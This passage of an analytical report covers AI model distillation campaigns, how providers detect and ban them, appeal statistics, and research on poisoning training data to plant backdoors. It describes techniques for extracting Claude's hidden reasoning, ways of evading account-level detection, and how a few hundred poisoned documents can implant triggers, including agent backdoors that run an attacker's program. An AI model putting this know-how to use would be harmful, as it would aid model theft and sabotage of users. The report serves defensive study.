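| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Not stated separately | Over 150,000 |
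| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated separately | Over 13 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Not stated for the whole period | Over 23 million |
| September | Moonshot, one instance | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Not stated | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day stretch | Over 3.4 million |
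| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |
| September | SenseTime and MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The rows cover periods of different lengths, and some may overlap, so they can't be added up or ranked. They also can't establish a trend. DeepSeek's figure rose from 150,000 in February to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, but Anthropic strengthened its detectors in between, which may explain part of the rise.

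Dividing the traffic between laboratories is also difficult. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so assigning each account to a single laboratory would attribute some exchanges to the wrong one. Some laboratories also used Claude for work other than collecting answers to copy. Alibaba's staff had it help build their internal systems for developing models, and Zhipu's staff had it write and score training tasks.

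There are no counts for SenseTime and MiniMax, and their methods would make counting difficult. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from applications and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. Here, every request comes from a person with an ordinary reason to send it, and the copying starts only after the answer has left the provider. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that it exists to collect exchanges for training.

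Monitoring accounts does little to stop copiers who buy transcripts, so providers also try to make the answers less useful for copying. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing the full text. This applies however a copier obtains a transcript, but honest customers also lose access to the full reasoning.

### Requests per account

At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, the average account sent roughly 850 requests a day (nearly 3 million requests divided by a little over 3,500 accounts). In the ten-day Moonshot case, the average account sent about 6 a day (300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts).

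If a provider allowed each account 500 requests a day, the average Alibaba account would reach the limit well before the end of the day, but the average Moonshot account would use only about 1% of it. A limit low enough to affect the Moonshot account would also block ordinary users who ask a chatbot several questions a day. Even the 500-request limit would inconvenience some honest customers, such as a programmer whose coding agent sends a request at every step. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Helen Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and said that companies' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success".

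A volume limit still makes copying harder. Sending 3 million requests a day under a daily limit of 500 per account takes at least 6,000 accounts. Each account needs an identity and a means of payment, and may leave evidence that links it to the others.

Moonshot's rate was low because, according to Anthropic, the requests came from Moonshot's own customers. They believed they were using Kimi, but Moonshot passed their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, sent requests that contained working passwords or keys. Anthropic says DeepSeek also passed on requests from selected users of coding tools. Any provider that investigates such accounts will therefore read the work of people who did not choose to use its model.

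Detectors that need a large sample have the same difficulty with low-volume accounts. The statistical test by Liu and colleagues worked best on windows of 1,500 requests. An account at the Alibaba campaign's peak rate would fill a window in under two days, while a Moonshot account would take about nine months. If the provider had linked the 5,380 Moonshot accounts and pooled their traffic, the window would fill in a little over an hour. Even then, the ordinary users' requests might not look unusual.

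Averages over a whole campaign can also hide short bursts of activity. The June letter's figures for Alibaba come to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or about 26 per day. At the later peak rate, an account would complete 1,150 exchanges in less than a day and a half. Many accounts used heavily for a day or two each would therefore produce the same low average as accounts used lightly for six weeks.

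### The signals that exposed them

In February, Anthropic published an approximate example of the prompts it saw, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with full reasoning. Thousands of businesses might send a similar prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A popular software template would explain the repetition, but it would be less likely to explain why so many accounts sent so many prompts aimed at that one ability.

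DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and coordinated timing, and they shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which here means spreading work over many accounts to get more done and avoid notice. Honest companies also balance loads, and in Khilar's tests their timing looked the same as a campaign's. The shared payment methods are stronger evidence than the timing in this case because the accounts supposedly belonged to different customers.

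During its campaign, MiniMax exposed itself by redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Unrelated customers switch at different times, because many honest developers try a new model on the day it comes out while some test for weeks first. A simultaneous switch is therefore good evidence that one party controls the accounts, but it doesn't show what that party intends.

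Anthropic's September report also describes a laboratory, not named in that passage, that probed Claude with over 12,000 requests. Each request used a different technique to try to make Claude reveal reasoning that it normally withholds. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked.

In the test run, the requests vary and most of them fail, so a search for repeated prompts may miss it, but a count of refusals should catch it. In the larger campaign, the requests are more alike and more of them succeed, so repetition becomes the better signal. A provider gains most by catching the test run, because it can close the gaps before the copier has collected much. Anthropic does not say whether it recognised the test run in time to do this. A safety tester working through a list of known tricks would leave much the same record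 as the test run, but would have no reason to go on to a larger campaign.

Naming the company behind a campaign requires further evidence. Anthropic says it used network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. This is the weakest evidence, since AI companies release models so often that almost any burst of traffic will come shortly before a release.

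### What Google and OpenAI reported

On 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's first disclosure, Google described one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini show its full reasoning in the user's language. The range of subjects suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it does not say how many accounts the attackers used or which signals the systems detected.

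Google attributes distillation attempts to researchers and private companies around the world and names none of them. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks. He cited Google's report, although its discussion of distillation doesn't mention China.

OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China on the same day. The News International quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions using third-party routers, which pass requests on and hide where they came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, adds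 that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using unauthorised resellers. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* points out that the letter suggests OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not ended it.

Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, treats OpenAI's letter as corroborating the pattern Anthropic described. The letter supports the case against DeepSeek, because two companies with separate records made similar accusations within two weeks. But the quoted passages provide no evidence about MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure.

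Agreement between the American companies about who is behind a campaign has since become weaker evidence, because one company may have got the idea from another. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Sharing helps each company recognise a campaign that moves between services. For example, Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's computer-security skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

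### Replies, doubts and what outsiders can check

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The lack of a response should not be read as an admission, especially when a company had little time to reply.

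The Chinese government has rejected the accusations in general terms. NDTV Profit quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying there is "no factual or legal basis" for claims of industrial-scale distillation. According to am730's *Anthropic指控月之暗面「出術」 用Claude回應Kimi用戶*, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American claims baseless and said China respects intellectual property. Both statements came before Anthropic's September report, so they do not address its details.

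The US government has sided with the American companies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, criticised foreign distillation campaigns. In July he accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic's September report doesn't support that claim. It says that most of the requests in the ten-day Moonshot case went to Opus, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It describes attempts on Fable in the Zhipu case.

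Outside experts have questioned how Anthropic presents the campaigns more than whether they took place. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said that "the boundary between legitimate use and adversarial exploitation is often blurry". Austin Horng-En Wang of RAND, an American research institute, suggested that Anthropic may have disclosed the campaigns in February partly to build a case against selling more advanced chips to Chinese companies. TechInformed reports both comments. Anthropic's post did argue for chip export controls. By September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it another reason to show that rivals' progress depends on its work.

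Outsiders can check very little of the evidence. For the network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published web domains and a network address that other companies could look up in their own records. Its account of the distillation campaigns includes no such list. Readers can confirm when MiniMax released a model or when Xiaomi's free trial ended, but they can't see the traffic that Anthropic compares with those dates.

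The claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed Claude's answers off as their own is easier to test. A customer who saved answers from that period could compare them with Claude's characteristic output, much as Zhang and colleagues tested unofficial sellers. If the answers closely matched Claude's and poorly matched those of the model the customer had asked for, that would be evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's logs. Comparing the companies' finished models with Claude is less useful, because those models could have learned to write like Claude from answers that people had posted on the web.

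Establishing how much the copying helped is even harder. Anthropic claimed in February that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic can tell from its logs which answers it sent, but not what the laboratories did with them or how well their models would have done without them. It says that in its own experiments distillation produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes the claim plausible, but confirming it would require the laboratories' training records.

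A court could order both sides to produce their records, but there are few legal grounds for a suit. Lawyers cited by TechInformed doubt that an AI company owns the copyright in its model's answers, which leaves mainly claims for breach of contract. Anthropic would then probably have to show that the laboratory itself, not just a reseller using a false name, had agreed to its terms.

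## Blocking an actor and noticing the return

A provider has little prospect of winning in court, so it relies mainly on its control over its own service. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among the company's enforcement actions. A provider's possible responses range from refusing one request to calling the police, and the more severe the response, the more harm a mistake does.

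### Choosing a response

The table sets out what evidence a provider should have before each response. These standards are proposals, not any company's published rules.

| Response | Evidence it should require | Harm if the finding is wrong | What the actor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | A high classifier score on that request | A customer loses one answer | This wording fails |
| Warn | One clear violation or several doubtful ones | Some people stop asking lawful questions | The provider is watching the account |
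| Slow the account | Unusual volume or timing | Delays, or a broken product for a business | Roughly where the limit lies |
| Restrict a feature | A known risk in the feature, even with no suspicion of the customer | Honest users lose the feature | Which feature the provider is protecting |
| Require proof of identity | Several signs of false details or resale | Lost privacy; people without accepted documents lose access | The account's details look false |
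| Ban one account | A violation that a person has confirmed, unless the harm is urgent | Lost work, records and perhaps income | The provider found this account, and roughly when |
| Ban a linked network | A confirmed violation, plus evidence of common control for each account | The same losses for many people at once | Which accounts the provider failed to link |
| Tell other providers | Facts that the other company can check | A customer may lose several services without knowing why | Usually nothing until another company acts |
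| Tell the police | Signs of serious harm to someone, or a legal duty to report | A frightening visit and perhaps a lasting record | Nothing until the police make contact |

A refusal needs the least evidence because an honest customer can usually recover from it, but it also gives someone probing the safeguards an immediate result. Anthropic also counters distillation with account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Charging makes failed attempts expensive. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that Anthropic may also block and charge for legitimate requests. It will earn money from these errors unless it refunds the charges.

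A provider can restrict a feature without knowing who the attacker is. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers had often done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

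Rate limits can force attackers to work more slowly to stay hidden, even when the limits catch nobody. Khilar simulated an attacker who knew how every timing detector worked. When each key had a tight quota and the attacker could run few requests at once, the best way of avoiding detection slowed the campaign by about 40%. With generous quotas, it barely slowed the campaign.

Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation, instead of banning them one by one, so that it can act against the whole campaign. This works only if the accounts are linked correctly. In one of Khilar's live tests, a campaign always sent its next request through the least busy key. Given a fifth of the campaign's accounts, the timing method produced a list of likely members, but only 29% of them belonged to the campaign. A provider that banned everyone on the list would ban more than two outsiders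 for each campaign account.

A ban can also punish the wrong person even when the provider has identified the right account. If intruders are using a stolen API key, the provider should cancel the key and warn its owner, who will probably want to help.

### When to wait

Investigators sometimes delay banning an actor because a ban would stop them from gathering more evidence. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This let Anthropic follow the campaign from the collection of answers to the model's launch.

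Observing an actor instead of blocking it risks letting the harm continue. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, another day of observation would have given away nearly 3 million more exchanges. In a computer intrusion, the harm falls on the victims, who have no say in the decision to wait. Anthropic describes criminals who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

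A short delay before banning may provide much of the benefit of a longer one. For several kinds of campaign, Khilar's method could rank the remaining accounts well within 20 minutes of receiving a few known ones. The provider could use that time to check for linked accounts and then ban them together, before the actor can move work between them. A longer wait is easier to justify if the provider can keep refusing the dangerous requests, sets a deadline and stops waiting as soon as someone outside the service is at risk. In the GTG-1002 espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts while it was still investigating.

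### Telling other companies

In two weeks of April, at least 25,000 people talked with invented personas on the network of fake dating apps. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind the network but couldn't remove the apps from people's phones, so it shared details of the publishers and their methods with Apple and Google. It also informed the AI companies whose models produced pictures and suggested replies for the operation.

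Publishing the same evidence would reach more defenders, but the operators could read it too. Anthropic publicly listed only infrastructure that it judged the operators controlled and that would be useful to others. OpenAI's account of its defences against distillation instead gives general lessons, which carry less risk of exposing a customer.

Companies that share warnings about attackers can also spread mistakes. If one company lists an address that belongs to a university network, five others may block it, and each may take the others' blocks as confirmation. Companies can reduce this risk by sending the underlying facts with dates and saying how confident they are, and by sending a correction whenever they reverse a ban. A recipient should look for a violation in its own records before banning anyone.

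### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered banning it and referring it to police. They banned it for breaking OpenAI's usage rules, but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

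OpenAI's stated test was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to SeekYourSounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm that has publicly demanded answers from OpenAI, is not a neutral source. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

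OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account or what she used it for, so it is impossible to tell how long OpenAI failed to recognise her or whether the account contained a clearer warning.

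In the letter, OpenAI says it has made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI says it would have referred the June 2025 account under these criteria. It also promises to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve how it detects repeat offenders and periodically assess the thresholds its automated systems use.

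O'Leary writes that OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria several months before the letter, so it may have started to loosen them before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the stricter test. A company that lowers its threshold should review those accounts, because some cases that fell just short of the old standard will meet the new one.

Under a looser test, police will also visit more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has cited the distress such visits cause as a reason for caution. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten of the owners will attack someone. If the company refers 500 account owners to the police, including eight of the ten attackers, the other 492 will be people who would not have attacked anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the police do, since a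 phone call to a relative does much less harm than an armed search.

### Recognising the same actor

To recognise a returning actor, a provider has to compare the new account with records it kept of the old one. The easiest things to compare are payment details and infrastructure, such as a card or private server that both accounts used. But actors can buy new cards and relays, and in the May 2026 platform case the operator returned within days under new identities.

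An actor who returns after being blocked often keeps the same wording and projects. They may reuse a long private prompt or continue the same unfinished program against the same victims. Switching projects would mean abandoning the work they wanted the model for. A match with the earlier activity is strongest when it involves details that were never public, such as an internal file name or an unusual mistake.

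Timing can sometimes help investigators predict the next account as well as recognise it. If Khilar's method has recovered the order in which a campaign uses its keys, an investigator may know which key the software will use after a ban. This does not help with a person who opens one new account and chats by hand, because there is no shared software to recognise.

Even a certain match to a banned account doesn't by itself justify banning the new one. A customer whom the provider banned by mistake may open a new account with the same card and continue the same work. Comparing the accounts will correctly show that they belong to the same person, but not that the first ban was justified, so reviewers should recheck the original violation before banning the second account. A project can also pass to an innocent colleague, whose account would then show the same work.

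Some of these comparisons don't require the provider to keep full conversations. It can store a fingerprint, a short code computed from a card number or prompt, and check new accounts for a match. A simple fingerprint only matches exact copies, so recognising a reworded prompt or a continued project usually requires keeping more of the original content.

### What bans and appeals can measure

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The nearly eightfold rise could mean that detection improved, abuse increased, the service grew or the same actors kept returning. An operator who replaces 1,000 banned accounts every week adds 52,000 bans a year and may lose almost no access.

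A drop in blocked accounts can mean that abuse has fallen. GitLab (2022), a service for storing and developing software, began asking people to pass an extra test when a login looked risky. Its staff and automated systems then blocked over 40% fewer accounts, and GitLab presented this as a reduction in abuse. The count alone can't confirm that, because blocks would also fall if the detectors were missing more abuse.

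Banned users can appeal to Anthropic. The table combines its recent figures with those in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Overturned appeals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
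| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 10.6% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of all harmless accounts that Anthropic wrongly banned. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many harmless accounts the service has and how many of them Anthropic banned, including those whose owners never appealed.

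Appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans in early 2026, so the published figures leave open how many of the other bans were mistakes. If the service had 100 million harmless accounts, those figures would fit a false-positive rate of 0.04%, with the 42,000 overturned bans as the only mistakes. They would also fit a rate of 1.2%, with 10.6% of all bans, or about 1.2 million, being mistakes.

People who appeal a ban also differ from those who don't. Someone who has lost years of saved work has a strong reason to appeal, while the owner of thousands of throwaway accounts may just open more. Some innocent people will give up, and some attackers will win their appeals, so the number of overturned bans could be lower or higher than the number of mistaken bans.

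Anthropic's page does not explain the rise from 3.3% to 10.6%. The cause could be more mistaken bans, more lenient reviewers or a change in who appeals. Anthropic could find out by having people re-examine a random sample of all bans, including the majority that nobody appealed.

### How quickly Anthropic says it acts

According to Khilar, Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for classifiers that have banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation. The bans come "often in less than two hours" from when an account joins a campaign. Khilar cites Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026.

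The two figures may not describe the same thing. Khilar connects the 0.1% with bans, but The Tribune connects it with the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* applies it more loosely to Anthropic's "safety system". If the rate is per request, a retailer that sends a million harmless requests a day could have up to 1,000 of them blocked by mistake. If it is per account, one honest customer in 1,000 would lose access.

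"Often" also leaves the typical time unknown, and the figure can only include accounts that Anthropic eventually caught. At the Alibaba campaign's peak rate, an account would send about 70 requests in two hours. The average account in the ten-day Moonshot case sent about one request every four hours. Catching an account that slow within two hours would usually mean acting on its first request, so the claim probably describes much busier accounts.

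If Anthropic really does ban busy accounts after about two hours, a copying operation the size of Alibaba's at its peak, with 3,500 accounts, would need about 42,000 new ones a day to keep going.

In the same post, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods reduced the data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic measured this by the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces). This is more useful than a count of bans because it measures what the copiers obtained. But it leaves out ordinary answers, which can also be used to train a model, and any extraction that Anthropic fails to notice.

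### Better measures

Four measures would give a better picture of whether enforcement works.

- Time to detection runs from an actor's first prohibited request to the first flag. The provider should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, because a few long campaigns may do most of the damage.
- Activity before the ban counts what the actor achieved in that time, such as answers collected or people contacted. An account caught after a month with ten requests may matter less than one caught after an hour with 10,000.
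- Time to return runs from the ban to the same actor's next use of the service. A long gap may mean that the ban worked or that the provider failed to recognise the actor, so it should be reported alongside the share of test returns that the provider catches.
- The share of the network found compares the accounts a provider identified with the estimated total.

A method that ecologists use to count animals can help estimate the total number of accounts in a campaign. Suppose investigators find 60 accounts through payment records and 50 through timing, with 30 on both lists. The timing list includes half of the accounts on the payment list (30 of 60). If it also includes half of all the campaign's accounts, the campaign has 100 accounts. The two lists together contain 80 different accounts, or 80% of the estimated total.

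This estimate assumes that neither method affects what the other finds and that the lists contain no unrelated accounts. If both methods mainly catch the same careless accounts, the true total will be higher than estimated and the share found will be lower. A provider can test its detectors more directly by having its own staff run a simulated campaign, get banned and return. The provider will know every account involved, although employees may not behave like real attackers.

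### Privacy and access

To recognise returning actors better, a provider usually has to keep more information about everyone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports an X user's objection that Anthropic's accusations against Chinese laboratories sounded like an announcement that it could easily identify anonymous users. This concern is reasonable because records that can connect an account to a laboratory's researcher might also identify a journalist or a patient. But OpenAI's failure to recognise Van Rootselaar's second account suggests that linking people to accounts isn't always easy.

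Anthropic's main argument for longer retention and identity checks comes from biology. Anthropic says a classifier can't reliably tell harmful purposes from beneficial ones in highly technical work, since the same compound may lead to a medicine or a poison. It therefore wants to use retained data and information about accounts and institutions, and to offer the most capable biological help through programmes for trusted users. The alternative may be to refuse that help to everyone. However, checks based on institutions favour people at well-known universities over independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons to ask.

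Anthropic can require an identity check when it detects signs such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers from handing over documents. For the customers it does check, the provider could accept several forms of proof, delete the documents afterwards and have a person review failures. A successful check shows only who opened the account, and that person can later sell it.

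Regional blocks exclude people because of where they are, not what they have done. Anthropic cites national security as its reason for not selling Claude in China. The blocks also create demand for proxy resellers, including among academics, as Zhang and colleagues' study of unofficial sellers shows. Honest users' traffic then helps hide attackers' traffic, which makes the resellers harder to police. A provider could reduce this problem by offering supervised access to known universities in blocked regions, but it would have to accept that some of their research has military uses.

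European law limits some of these practices without forbidding them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. It also accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process data. It sets no fixed time limit for abuse logs, so a provider that wants to keep them longer has to justify the need. A count of the returning actors that the provider recognised only from older records would be much stronger evidence than a few selected cases. Under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, Anthropic publishes reports on enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai.

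## Finding poisoned examples in training data

An attacker who plants documents for a model to learn from may have no account to ban. The developer can instead look for the documents in the training data or for their effects in the trained model.

Attackers poison training data mainly to insert a backdoor, plant a false fact or make the model worse at everything. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary tests won't reveal it. A planted false fact, such as a wrong dose for a medicine, can come out whenever somebody asks about that subject, so a tester who asks the right question can find it. Ordinary tests should catch a general decline in performance, though they don't show whether an attacker or a careless choice of data caused it.

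### How a few examples can change a model

During training, a model reads text in small batches. After each batch, the training software slightly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text better. If a million documents name Paris as the capital of France, a few that name another city will make little difference. But an attacker who wants a backdoor can choose a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data. Every document containing the trigger then trains the model toward the same behavior, with no clean documents to counteract it.

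Training data that contains a false claim usually also contains true statements that contradict it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation produced models that were more likely to make medical errors. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical concepts in The Pile, and the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. Because fewer true statements contradict a false claim about an obscure medicine, an attacker would probably need fewer documents to plant it than to plant one about blood pressure.

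### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of training data that an attacker controls or the number of poisoned documents matters. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

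The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). As is normal, they gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They also tried some variations in the amount of data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

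The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

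In an experiment that used less compute, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch. The researchers suggest that success may depend on the number of separate adjustments to the weights, but they did not settle the question.

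The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API gave similar results.

The pre-training experiments, however, tested only backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch languages. They don't show that 250 web pages could teach a model to help with crimes or sabotage a user's work. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result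 to bigger models is an extrapolation.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

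The attack still worked after the clean training. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the harmful command. When the trigger was text that occurs naturally on the target's machine, such as part of a file path, the attack worked on 13.1% of requests to the smallest model, 51.9% to the middle one and 92.7% to the largest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the attack worked on 10.5% of requests to the largest model.

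Counting the best of 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If the tries were independent and all requests equally vulnerable, an 8% chance of success per try would be enough to reach 92.7%. The measure is still appropriate for an attacker who needs only one success and can wait for many users to meet the trigger.

In their main tests, Hu and colleagues also poisoned 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250-document test. When Hu and colleagues reduced the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded. That amount is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document test, but an occasional success doesn't establish that a few hundred documents can reliably plant a harmful backdoor that lasts.

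Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. The poisoned models never issued the harmful command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger.

### Why a random check fails

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and checks 100,000 at random. On average the sample will contain 0.025 poisoned documents (100,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000), so the developer has about a 2.5% chance of drawing even one. To have a 95% chance, it would need to check about 12 million documents. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which might look like an ordinary page with an odd phrase in it.

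Checks therefore have to focus on documents that are more likely than average to be poisoned. Suppose a search for pages that recently changed owner finds a million documents, including 200 of the 250 poisoned ones. A random sample of 100,000 of these would contain about 20 poisoned documents.

Since the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a filter can help without being perfect. One that removes 90% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 25, which is fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. An attacker who expected the filter would have to plant 2,500 documents to get 250 through, which takes more work and gives other checks ten times as many documents to find.

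### Where a document came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and whether it has changed since. It is usually the easiest thing to check first because a developer can do it without judging the text.

Many web datasets are lists of addresses, and each developer downloads the pages or pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to poison web data. In "split-view" poisoning, the content at an address changes after the list is compiled but before a developer downloads it. This can happen when a website's registration lapses and a stranger buys the name. "Frontrunning" targets sites such as Wikipedia that publish snapshots of their pages. A bad edit made just before a snapshot can stay in the copy after volunteers have removed it from the site. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on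 poisoned fine-tuning, such manipulation costs little money.

A content hash, a fingerprint of a file that matches only an exact copy, protects against the split-view problem. The person who compiles the list publishes a hash for every item, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. This works only if the original content was clean. The developer also loses every harmless page that has changed, even if the only change is a corrected spelling mistake or an updated date, so hashes suit books, papers and other finished files better than news sites.

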